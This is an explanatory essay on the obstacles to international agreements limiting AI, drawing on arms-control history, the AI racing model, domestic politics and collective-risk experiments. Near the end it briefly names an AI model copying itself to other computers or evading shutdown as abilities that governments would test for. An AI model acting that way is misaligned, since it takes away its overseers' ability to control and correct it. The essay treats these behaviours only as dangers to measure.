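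The trade-off disappears when intelligence services can see enough from outside. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, for example, limited battleships without any inspections. Negotiators can also design inspections that reveal less. For the missile treaty of 1987, the United States devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. A neutral inspector could also help if both sides trust it to keep secrets, though the case of Iraq shows why they might not.

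Coe and Vaynman chose their cases, but the cases are varied, and the arms races in them account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Their evidence is less convincing for their view that domestic opposition to arms control is mainly a by-product of the trade-off.

The trade-off is harsher for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 technologies with both military and civilian uses on two measures. The first is how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart, which determines how much inspection a deal needs. The second is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology, which determines how many other secrets an inspector might see.

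| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since about 1970: the best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with little or no inspection |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: states accept intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones and satellites since about 1970: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the last cell, and predict that attempts to limit military AI will fail even if both sides would gain from restraint. They suggest rules on how states use AI rather than what AI they possess, but admit that states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

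Their comparison is a serious warning, but it did not include AI. They left out technologies that only support or improve weapons, such as microprocessors, and much of AI belongs in that group. Their prediction also concerns military uses, which an inspector could recognise only by examining the inner workings of a system. A cap on training would give inspectors something easier to find, because training the most capable models takes large data centres. But the same data centre might also serve banks, drug companies and the armed forces, so the other half of the problem would remain.

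### Racing for a decisive advantage

The best-known model of an AI race appears in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. Each unit of safety reduces the team's capability by one unit, and the team with the most capability left wins. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

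Suppose two teams know each other's strength and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *Δ*, which is also roughly the follower's expected payoff from doing so. If the follower accepts defeat, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader stays ahead only if *s* − *Δ* is no greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, so the highest safety it can choose without being overtaken is *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity cuts it to 40%. With full enmity and a lead of 0.1, it is 90%.

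Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities. Their model includes no verifiable agreement, so it doesn't show that inspection would backfire. But the finding is a reason to design inspections that reveal whether a country is keeping the rules without revealing how advanced its technology is.

The model assumes that the first team to succeed gains what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for complete world domination. Much of the argument over racing depends on whether AI would give the winner such a lead.

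*Against racing to AGI* sets out the case for racing before rejecting it. Supporters of racing believe that AGI is feasible soon and that whoever controls it could automate most work, including research, and turn the resulting economic lead into a military one. They argue that if AI also speeds up AI research, a small lead could quickly become a huge one. They fear that an authoritarian state would use such power to dominate the world permanently, and they expect some rival to seek that power whatever their own country does.

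They also answer the charge of recklessness by arguing that AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, and that delay would postpone these benefits. They add that slowing AI down could slow safety research as well, because safety researchers need to study the most capable models and may need those models' help. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI.

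Opponents reply that a hurried developer has less time to make sure it can control the system, and that a small group within the winning country might seize it. They also doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest. Turning better software into factories and weapons takes time, during which the methods may spread, and a rival with nuclear weapons could still threaten to use them. It is also uncertain whether the rival would race even if the first country did not. A country that announces a race gives its rival a strong reason to join in, as the security dilemma predicts.

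American officials had a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb. Jervis reports that opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union get ahead for a while, whereas supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". The United States tested a hydrogen bomb first, in 1952. The Soviet Union followed within three years, and neither country came to dominate the other. The comparison supports the sceptics, but only partly, because an advanced AI, unlike a hydrogen bomb, might help its owner design the next one.

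If AI could give one country a decisive advantage, the supporters of racing are right that losing would be terrible. But a rival that believed this would also have the strongest reason to attack before it lost, and governments would have to detect cheating almost immediately for an agreement to hold. If AI instead gives countries large leads that others can later close, losing the race is bearable, and two governments could keep an agreement even if each took some months to catch the other cheating.

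## Models of domestic politics: why governments cannot deliver what they might agree

Two governments can agree about a danger, trust each other and have a reliable way to catch cheating, and still fail to conclude an agreement because one of them can't get it accepted at home. Models of free riding and rivalry leave this out because they treat each country as a single actor. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes negotiation as a two-level game, in which each leader negotiates with foreign leaders and also with legislators, ministries, industries and party allies at home. A concession that makes sense in the international negotiation may lose the leader their job at home.

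A country's win-set is the range of international deals that its government could get accepted at home. Two countries can reach an agreement only if their win-sets overlap. Suppose A and B are negotiating limits on AI training, on a scale of strictness from 0 (no limits) to 100 (a complete ban). A can ratify anything up to 40, and B finds a deal worthwhile only at 30 or above, so any deal from 30 to 40 is possible. Then A's government loses its majority and needs the support of an opposition that will accept nothing stricter than 25. No deal is now possible, even though the danger and both leaders' views are unchanged.

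Ratification in this sense can happen without a vote. If a debtor government promises austerity to the International Monetary Fund and the unions refuse to cooperate, Putnam counts the deal as rejected. People at home also compare a deal with having no deal, so those who don't fear having no deal will accept few agreements. Putnam therefore expected self-sufficient countries such as the United States to make fewer agreements and drive harder bargains. Legislators who doubt that advanced AI is dangerous would shrink their country's win-set in the same way.

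Putnam calls it involuntary defection when a government breaks a promise because it lacks support at home. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule, the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. Threatening retaliation works poorly if the negotiators never meant to cheat. Partners also find it hard to tell involuntary defection from the voluntary kind, since a government that has changed its mind can blame its parliament.

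If Putnam is right, some agreements should collapse after leaders sign them, and others should never be signed because negotiators can see that they lack the votes at home. Deals that are never signed leave little evidence, which makes the theory hard to test.

### When tied hands and divided countries help

A small win-set can help a negotiator. Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that a negotiator who visibly can't make concessions is in a strong position. If A's limit falls from 40 to 32 rather than to 25, the possible deals run from 30 to 32, all close to what A wanted. During the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty would have to be acceptable to at least 67 senators.

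Negotiators exaggerate their limits because the tactic works. If A pretends its limit is 28, B may walk away from talks that could have succeeded. Putnam found that even at successful summits, officials usually misjudged the other side's domestic politics.

Disagreement within a country makes a deal harder when it is between people who want a deal and people who want none, but it can make one easier when people disagree about which deal they want. Suppose 45% of voters would accept only a treaty on chips, 45% would accept only a treaty on training, and 10% would accept either. Both treaties would get 55% against no agreement, so the negotiator can bring home whichever one the other country prefers. If 90% would accept only the chip treaty and 10% would accept either, the training treaty would get just 10%.

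Putnam's main example is the Bonn summit of 1978. West Germany promised to stimulate its economy, Japan to aim for faster growth, and the United States to lift price controls on domestic oil. The leaders carried out nearly everything they had promised. Each government contained a powerful minority that already wanted the policy that the other countries were demanding. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt publicly resisted a stimulus that he privately favoured. An international bargain could also offer domestic opponents benefits that no domestic bargain could. An American opponent of higher oil prices might accept them in return for more jobs in export industries, but only foreign governments could supply the faster growth abroad that would create those jobs.

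### Few losers, many winners

Olson's logic of free riding also applies within a country. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $2 billion each and be worth $200 each to 100 million people. The public would gain $20 billion and the companies would lose $10 billion. Yet each company has reason to spend heavily to stop the rule, while hardly any citizen will spend an afternoon defending a $200 benefit.

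The American political scientist James Q. Wilson built a theory of regulation on this contrast. *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2021) explains that Wilson put clean air among the issues where a few pay and many benefit. Someone, often a campaign group, has to organise the beneficiaries before they have any influence. Farm subsidies are the reverse, since a few well-organised recipients benefit and the public barely notices the cost.

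Agreements on shared risks, like clean air, benefit many people at once. If concentrated interests block these agreements, the opposition should come from a handful of identifiable industries, and the agreements that pass should contain exemptions or payments for those industries. An agreement should also be more likely to pass when its costs are spread thinly, even if the total is higher. A treaty that failed because ordinary voters disliked it would count against the view that concentrated interests are the obstacle.

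Leaders can sometimes buy off opponents. Jimmy Carter's White House offered public works projects, among other inducements, to persuade wavering senators to support the Panama Canal treaties. Putnam advises valuing such offers by the votes they change. A large trade concession that pleases people who already support a treaty achieves less than a small one that wins over someone undecided.

### Owners who stand to lose everything

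Colgan and colleagues go further, arguing that scholars of climate politics have paid too much attention to free riding. They see a contest between owners of assets that cause climate change, such as oil fields, and owners of assets that it threatens, such as coastal houses. Climate policy lowers the value of the first kind. They count labour as an asset too, so a miner whose skills are worth little outside the mine is in much the same position as the mine's owner. They call the politics "existential" when people could entirely lose something central to their lives. In the Polish town of Bełchatów, for instance, one coal and power company employs 8,000 people, and most other residents depend on it indirectly.

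Observers can distinguish obstruction from free riding by checking whether a country tries to stop others from acting. A free rider welcomes action by others, while an obstructer tries to prevent it because action anywhere reduces the value of what it owns. Saudi Arabia worked hard to undermine a scientific report on limiting warming to 1.5°C, which makes little sense for a free rider but a great deal of sense for a country that depends on selling oil. A guarantee that every other country will do its share would reassure a government worried about free riders but alarm an oil exporter.

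The theory also predicts that firms will change sides when their assets change. Some car makers that used to resist climate policy began to support it once they hoped to profit from electric vehicles. Because wealth brings political influence, a policy that shrinks an industry also weakens its ability to fight the next policy. An early success can therefore make later policies easier to pass, while delay can make them harder.

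Governments can offer asset owners compensation, though owners may hold out if they expect a better price later. Colgan and colleagues draw a comparison with the abolition of slavery. The British Parliament paid slave owners, while in the United States bargaining failed and civil war followed. In *Existential Politics*, Green, one of those colleagues, instead proposes using international rules on tax, finance and trade to create more owners of green assets and constrain the owners of fossil ones.

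The evidence is mostly examples. The five biggest private oil companies spend more than $200 million a year on climate lobbying, but that figure alone doesn't show how many policies they have stopped. Norway has plenty of oil but is still fairly favourable to climate policy. Colgan and colleagues attribute this partly to culture and partly to Norway having moved its oil wealth into a more flexible investment fund. Obstruction and free riding can also occur together.

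Limits on AI training would reduce the value of companies whose investors are counting on more powerful models. Data centres would lose less value, since their owners could still use them to run existing models. Limits on AI may also lack a source of political support that climate policy has, because floods and fires gradually give property owners and insurers a reason to organise, whereas a sudden AI catastrophe would give its victims no time to do so.

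### When cooperation becomes a party issue

For decades, most voters paid little attention to international organisations and left them to officials. De Vries, Hobolt and Walter (2021) argue in *Politicizing International Cooperation* that this changes when people are unhappy with some form of cooperation and a politician sees an advantage in taking up their complaint. Outsiders have the most to gain from this, because established parties are often committed to the existing institutions and split internally over them. The discontent then needs a route into policy, such as a referendum or an election that the politician can win.

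Such politicians can find support in public opinion. In 2013 surveys in countries on several continents, 68% of respondents agreed that international bodies should have the right to enforce solutions to problems such as pollution, but only 37% thought their own country should follow an international decision that its government disagreed with. Campaigners for and against a treaty could therefore both truthfully claim public support.

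De Vries and colleagues counted 84 referendums on international cooperation between 1972 and 2019, most of them about European integration. Voters rejected new or continued cooperation in about half of those held from 2010 onward. Governments tend to hold referendums on questions that are already contested, so this figure overstates how often the public would reject cooperation in general.

If politicians and institutions matter this much, members of the same organisation should react to it very differently. Austria and Britain both had strong movements against the European Union, but only Britain left, after a referendum. In Austria, coalition partners restrained the anti-EU Freedom Party, and no government held a referendum on the EU after the country joined. *Domestic Politicization of International Institutions*, an analysis of party manifestos from 22 mostly rich countries, also finds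 that scholars overestimate the role of globalisation and neglect the role of institutions.

Public argument can also strengthen cooperation. Swiss voters rejected United Nations membership in 1986, with 76% against, and accepted it in 2002, with 54.6% in favour, after which the issue largely left Swiss politics. Most international bodies never attract this sort of public attention. An incident channel for AI could probably avoid it too, but a ban on superintelligence could not, because it would affect powerful companies and products people use.

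### Promises that may not survive an election

Polarisation, the growing distance and hostility between a country's political camps, shrinks the win-set because the opposition has less reason to help a president succeed. It also makes promises less believable. The Stanford political scientist Kenneth Schultz argued in *The Perils of Polarization for U.S. Foreign Policy* (2017) that commitments to allies and adversaries become harder to make when policy swings sharply with each change of governing party, according to a summary by the Niskanen Center, an American think tank.

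The earlier model of cheating suggests how much this could matter. With a discount factor *δ* of 0.9, cooperation survived if the victim responded to cheating within six periods. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance in each period that a new government in one country openly ends the agreement. Future cooperation is then worth less to both sides, as if *δ* had fallen to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and cooperation survives only if the victim responds within three periods. The risk is even more damaging to deals that require one side to give something up first. If B gives up 10 at the start and gains 2 a year, it breaks even only after five years, which is longer than an American presidential term.

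The United States faces a further difficulty because a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators who vote. Suppose all 100 vote, and each has a maximum strictness they will accept, with one senator's limit at each number from 1 to 100. A deal at 50 would get 51 votes, but only deals up to 34 would get the necessary 67. B needs at least 30, so a treaty between 30 and 34 is still possible. Now suppose the Senate is polarised. The 53 senators in the president's party accept anything up to 70, while the other 47 accept nothing above 20. A simple majority would approve a deal at 70, but no treaty above 20 can get 67 votes, and B won't sign one below 30.

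A president can avoid the two-thirds vote by making an executive agreement, but the next president can usually abandon it just as easily. In the example, the choice is between a treaty too weak for B and a stronger deal that may last only until the other party wins. Barack Obama concluded the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran without submitting it to the Senate as a treaty, and Donald Trump withdrew from it in 2018. Roll Call's *The Senate's treaty oversight has atrophied just as it's needed most* (2022) reports that the Senate often fails to reach two-thirds on major treaties, largely because of polarisation, and that power has shifted to the president. A 2020 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, cites Schultz's work to argue that Senate approval had become nearly impossible by the Obama years. The Senate did, however, approve the New START nuclear treaty with Russia in 2010.

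If polarisation is responsible, reversals should follow changes of party more often than changes of leader within a party, and foreign governments should ask for more of their benefits up front. The parties may be less divided than this explanation implies. The SSRC, an American social science organisation, points out that in 2017 Congress passed new sanctions on Russia almost unanimously, against Trump's wishes, and that both parties later protected the budget for diplomacy and foreign aid. But neither vote required Congress to accept limits on the United States in return for limits on a rival.

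The Senate rule also does not explain every failure. Putnam cites evidence that perhaps 80% of the American public and of the Senate would have accepted the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 with certain reservations, and that Britain and France could have accepted those reservations too. President Woodrow Wilson refused to accept them.

### Do autocracies escape these limits?

A ruler who doesn't have to persuade a parliament or face an election should have a larger win-set. Putnam accepts this, but adds that such a ruler has a weaker bargaining position, because foreigners are less likely to believe that domestic politics limit what he can concede.

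Autocrats also have people to satisfy, including generals, party officials and the heads of state-owned companies. In 1930, Japan's constitution, as its leaders then interpreted it, gave the armed forces a special role in approving the London naval treaty. Autocracy doesn't protect a country from fights over assets either. The Saudi state itself depends on oil, so the government has reason to obstruct climate agreements even without lobbying.

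An autocrat's promises may be no more durable than a democracy's, because a leader who can sign an agreement without anyone's approval can often leave it the same way. When senators from both American parties approve a treaty, foreign governments get some evidence of how the next administration will behave. An autocrat's signature gives them no such evidence about his successor. Democracies lose much of this advantage when they are polarised.

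If autocracies escaped domestic limits, they should join more agreements than democracies, and their industries should have little effect on the terms. Outsiders would struggle to check the second prediction because much of the bargaining inside an autocracy is secret. A Chinese negotiator can look up how American senators voted on earlier agreements, but an American has no comparable way to find out which officials or companies in China could block a deal on AI.

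## Laboratory experiments on preventing a shared loss

The explanations so far rest mostly on models and on historical cases that scholars picked to illustrate them. In a laboratory, researchers can separately vary the size of a danger, the cost of preventing it and what each player knows. This lets them test whether people respond to a shared danger as the models predict, though they can't reproduce a government.

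### The collective-risk game

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the game on which most later experiments build. Thirty groups of six students played it. Each student started with €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. The target was €120, which a group would reach exactly if everyone gave €2 every round. Players kept whatever they had not contributed if their group reached the target, and risked losing all of it if the group fell short.

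| Chance of losing the rest if the group fails | Average result if nobody contributes | Result if everyone gives €20 | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk of loss was 10%, the players were right not to pay, because preventing the loss wasn't worth €20 to each of them. At 90%, full cooperation would have left everyone with five times as much money, on average, as doing nothing, yet half of the groups still failed. Each player could hope to save a few euros by giving less and letting the others make up the difference.

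In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) later repeated the 90% version with fifteen groups, and 60% of them succeeded at the first attempt. Practice may help, since across all the versions they ran, 40% of groups succeeded in their first game and 67% in their third.

### Known and unknown thresholds

In these games everyone knows that €120 is enough to prevent the loss. Barrett argued that this knowledge makes preventing a disaster a coordination game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. If the threshold is known, a country that does slightly less than its share brings on the whole disaster, but if the threshold could lie anywhere in a wide range, the same shortfall raises the chance of disaster only a little.

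*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this on 500 German students in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each player. If the group bought too few chips to reach the threshold, the disaster occurred and each player lost €15. Players first proposed a target and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding, and then decided once how many chips to buy.

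Suppose the others have done their share and one player considers withholding a €1 chip. This saves €0.95, the €1 minus the €0.05 the chip would have paid the player. If the threshold is known, the missing chip causes the disaster, which costs the player €15. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 145 to 155 chips, the missing chip raises the chance of disaster by one in ten, an average loss of €1.50, so the chip is still worth buying. If the range is 140 to 160, the average loss is only €0.75, which is less than the saving. The saving equals the average loss when the range is about 15.8 chips wide (15/0.95).

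| Where the threshold could lie | Groups certain to avoid the disaster | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down almost exactly where the theory predicted. In the 145–155 condition, even the six groups that weren't certain to avoid the loss had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. The collapse also cost players money. With the widest range, each player would have finished with €30 if everyone had bought every chip they could, compared with €16 if nobody had bought any.

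In an earlier experiment with 400 students, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg tested uncertainty about the size of the loss separately from uncertainty about the threshold. Groups cooperated about as well when they didn't know the size of the loss as when they did, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't know the threshold. The first result makes sense because a player who considers only the average loss would make the same choice whether the loss is certain to be €15 or only averages €15. The two papers give the same results for the known threshold and for the widest range, so they probably share those groups and are not independent tests.

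*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an independent experiment in Australia with 240 people in groups of six. Each person received $40 and had ten rounds in which to contribute. When the threshold was known to be $120, nine of ten groups reached it. When it could be anything from $0 to $240, only three of ten gave at least $120. The average group gave $119 with the known threshold and $101 with the uncertain one, very close to the €121 and €101 in an earlier experiment with the same design.

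In two further conditions, the players learned halfway through that the range had narrowed. Narrowing it to $84–156 barely helped, with four of ten groups reaching $120. Seven groups reached it when the range narrowed to $108–132, although with so few groups the improvement could be due to chance.

Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, then ran a larger version online, with 750 people in groups of five, and got a more mixed result. When reaching the middle of the range took half of a group's money, groups gave no less under uncertainty than with a known threshold, possibly, the researchers suggest, because their range was narrower than in earlier studies. When reaching the threshold took three-quarters of the money, only 64% of groups gave enough even though they knew exactly where it was, and 28% gave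 that much under uncertainty. Knowing the threshold is therefore not always enough to prevent the loss when doing so is expensive.

Most experiments also tell players how likely each possible threshold is, as *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) points out. Governments facing a new danger don't even know these odds. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, studies have produced mixed results on whether not knowing the odds makes cooperation worse.

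### Inequality, pledges and punishment

Countries also start from unequal positions. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, put 240 students in groups of six and had a computer make their first three rounds of contributions. In the unequal groups, three "poor" players had to give €4 a round, which left each with €28, while three "rich" players gave nothing and kept €40. The players then chose their own contributions, with a 50% chance of losing everything if their group missed the target. Some groups could also announce what they intended to give.

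| | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal start | 5 of 10 groups succeeded | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal start | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

From then on, the poor players had nothing to gain from equal sharing, because they could expect €14 whether they paid their share or gambled on the disaster not happening. Groups succeeded when the rich players gave more early on. In the first free round, rich players gave an average of €3.17 in successful groups and €2.06 in failing ones. The players also disagreed about what was fair, with 90% of the poor but only 62% of the rich saying that the rich should give more. A country that is behind in AI may likewise see nothing to gain from a freeze at current levels.

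These comparisons are shaky because each condition had only ten groups. The increase from two successes to six is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Without pledges, half of the equal groups succeeded, compared with one in ten in the original game at the same 50% risk. This may be because players had already paid part of the cost in the compulsory rounds. A player who contributed nothing after those rounds could expect €17, less than the €20 for reaching the target.

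Pledges worked well in this experiment, although they were not binding. Over the last three rounds, groups with an equal start promised €29.6 and gave €30. But in the chip experiment, fewer than one player in five kept a pledge when the range of possible thresholds was widest. People kept their promises when they had a reason to, as the models of the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma predict. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) found that having players review each other's pledges influenced their targets and pledges more than their contributions. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, communication helped willing players to persist but had no effect on determined free riders.

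Punishment can get free riders to contribute. In Fehr and Gächter's *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), groups of four received 20 tokens a round. Each token contributed paid 0.4 to every member, so it cost the giver 0.6 and brought the group 1.6. Without punishment, contributions fell towards zero over ten rounds. When players could pay to reduce each other's earnings, contributions rose, coming close to the maximum in groups whose members stayed together. Players punished free riders even when the groups changed every round and the punisher had nothing to gain, behaviour that Barrett's model of treaties rules out.

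Punishment doesn't increase cooperation everywhere. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran a similar experiment in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). In some cities, players also punished the most generous contributors, and cooperation barely improved. Governments that punish a powerful country also have to fear retaliation, which Fehr and Gächter's students didn't because they were anonymous.

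### From students to governments

The players in these experiments risked only small sums, and those in the Australian study went home with about $20 on average. It is hard to say which way this biases the results, because a government has far more to lose from a disaster but also far more to save by leaving the work to others. Using students is probably a smaller problem, because in the larger online experiment, which recruited adults aged 18 to 79, uncertainty still reduced success when the threshold was expensive to reach.

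The missing domestic audience matters more because diplomacy depends so much on what people at home will accept. Milinski and colleagues tested this in 2016 by dividing groups of 18 people into six "countries" of three. In each country, one person played for all three while the other two watched. In the first game, the computer picked the representatives at random, and 33% of these groups reached the target, compared with 60% of groups of six people playing for themselves. With fifteen groups of each kind, the difference in success could be due to chance, but the representatives also contributed significantly less than people playing for themselves.

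The countries could then re-elect their representatives or vote them out. The representatives they re-elected after the first game had contributed less than those they voted out. Selfish representatives could often contribute little without making the group fail, because the others learned to make up the difference. This is another example of Schelling's advantage of tied hands. By the third game, groups with representatives reached the target more often than groups in which all 18 people decided for themselves, but the difference was not statistically significant.

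None of these climate games pays a player for finishing ahead of the others, so they provide evidence about free riding in the face of a disaster but very little about rivalry.

### An AI race between strangers

Experiments with people on AI races are still rare. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports on 338 online participants who each played a company racing one competitor. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize, or the two shared it if they were level. But anyone who won or tied might suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The chance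 of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at a maximum of 90% than at 60%, and that people who generally dislike risk would play safe more often. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns and found that players tended to copy their rivals. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. Players who were behind also chose unsafe more often than players who were ahead.

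This looks like the security dilemma, but the evidence is preliminary. A pattern found after the original predictions failed needs a new experiment to confirm it, and this one doesn't establish that one player's choice caused the other's. Han also received funding for the work from the Future of Life Institute. Most importantly, the players were rivals, but an unsafe player endangered nobody else. An experiment that added this rivalry to the shared disaster of the climate games would be a much better guide to AI agreements.

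### A threshold nobody can locate

Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before its makers could lose control of it, or whether there is a single threshold. The threshold experiments suggest that this uncertainty makes cooperation harder. Each new model adds only a small and disputed amount to the danger, while the benefits of building it are immediate. A government could accept each model for that reason and end up past the threshold.

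In the formula behind the chip experiment, the dividing line is the loss divided by the saving, so players can cooperate under more uncertainty when the disaster is worse. Had the loss been €95 instead of €15, players should have been able to cooperate even if the threshold could have been anywhere between 100 and 200. Governments that believed AI could kill everyone might therefore hold back without knowing exactly where the danger begins. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test losses that large, and governments are far from agreeing that the loss from AI would be so great.

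To locate the threshold more precisely, scientists would first need something to measure. Compute is easy to count, but it is an imperfect guide to danger because better methods can produce a more capable model with the same chips. Tests of particular abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself to other computers or evade shutdown, measure more directly what governments fear. A model staying under control in realistic tests is some evidence that the threshold is further off, while a model evading its controls is evidence that it is near. Both governments would have to believe the results, which is a reason to let each side's scientists run the same tests.

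Modest progress in forecasting may not be enough, because a forecast that the danger lies "somewhere in the next few generations of models" resembles the wide ranges that did not improve cooperation in the laboratory. A precise warning may also come too late. In the online experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues, some groups learned halfway through that the threshold was much higher than they had thought. These groups raised their contributions sharply, but at most 36% of the groups reached the middle of the new range.

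Even knowing a threshold fairly precisely can encourage people to leave too little margin for error. When the Australian players learned that the threshold lay between $108 and $132, seven of ten groups gave at least $120, but only two gave the $132 needed to be sure of avoiding the loss. An AI agreement would need to set its limit well below the level at which scientists expect trouble.

Governments can also set a limit themselves, such as a cap on the compute used to train a model. Exceeding the cap might not cause a disaster, but everyone would know where it was. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that where fear of an uncertain threshold doesn't deter countries, penalties such as trade restrictions have to. Whether countries complied with a compute cap would depend on how quickly governments could detect a violation and whether they were willing to punish it.

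## Statistics on treaties and on rising tension

Governments have signed more than 250,000 treaties, yet until recently nobody had put together the research on whether they work. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) did so for treaties among more than two countries. A search of about 24,000 records found 224 statistical studies, but only 82, covering 53 treaties, reported their results in enough detail to be combined.

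The studies measured different outcomes, from child labour to migration, so the reviewers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of how uncertain the estimate is). A high Z-statistic means that researchers can be confident a treaty had some effect, but the effect may be small. Suppose one treaty is estimated to cut a pollutant by 2%, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, and another is estimated to cut it by 20%, with a standard error of 20 percentage points. The first result has a Z-statistic of 4 and the second has 1, although the second treaty may have cut the pollutant by ten times as much.

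Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In the other five fields (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security), the review found no measurable benefit, and some treaties may have done harm. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports the worst results for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Studies associated that treaty with more child labour and worse human rights practices. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

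The reviewers also compared four features of treaties: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement, meaning penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was associated with better results. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. Mathieu Poirier, one of the reviewers, says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that treaties among fewer than about five countries seemed to achieve more than those with hundreds of signatories, perhaps because small groups are already like-minded or feel more accountable to each other.

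Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they include enforcement, but this goes further than the evidence. They accept that researchers have studied many treaties too little to show a benefit, so a treaty with no measurable effect may still have one. Governments also choose which treaties include penalties. If they accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, those treaties will look more effective even if nobody is ever punished. The review also left out treaties between two countries, including most of the nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow, so it would exclude an AI agreement between Washington and Beijing.

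Still, the finding on transparency is some evidence against the hope that openness about AI models will be enough. In the model of cheating described earlier, detecting violations deters cheating only if the victim responds.

### What high compliance proves

By the early 1990s, a more optimistic group of lawyers and political scientists, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, had concluded that governments mostly comply with treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. They attributed most violations to vague wording, governments' lack of means to comply, or social and economic changes outside governments' control. They recommended clarifying the rules, helping struggling governments comply, and making every government's conduct visible.

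Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, objected that governments choose which treaties to sign. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the school orchestras. She counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no more than in a district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless, although the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

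A treaty's difficulty here means what Downs and colleagues call its depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose ten countries promise to stay below a limit and all ten do. If nine would have stayed below it anyway, compliance is perfect but the treaty has changed the behaviour of only one. Similarly, an AI treaty that required developers to run tests they already run would have excellent compliance without changing what they do.

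Deeper treaties need stronger punishment because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that each start with tariffs of 100%. If they agree to cut them by 5%, the threat of returning to high tariffs for two periods is enough to deter cheating. Larger cuts need longer punishments, and in their example even the threat of a permanent return to high tariffs can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%.

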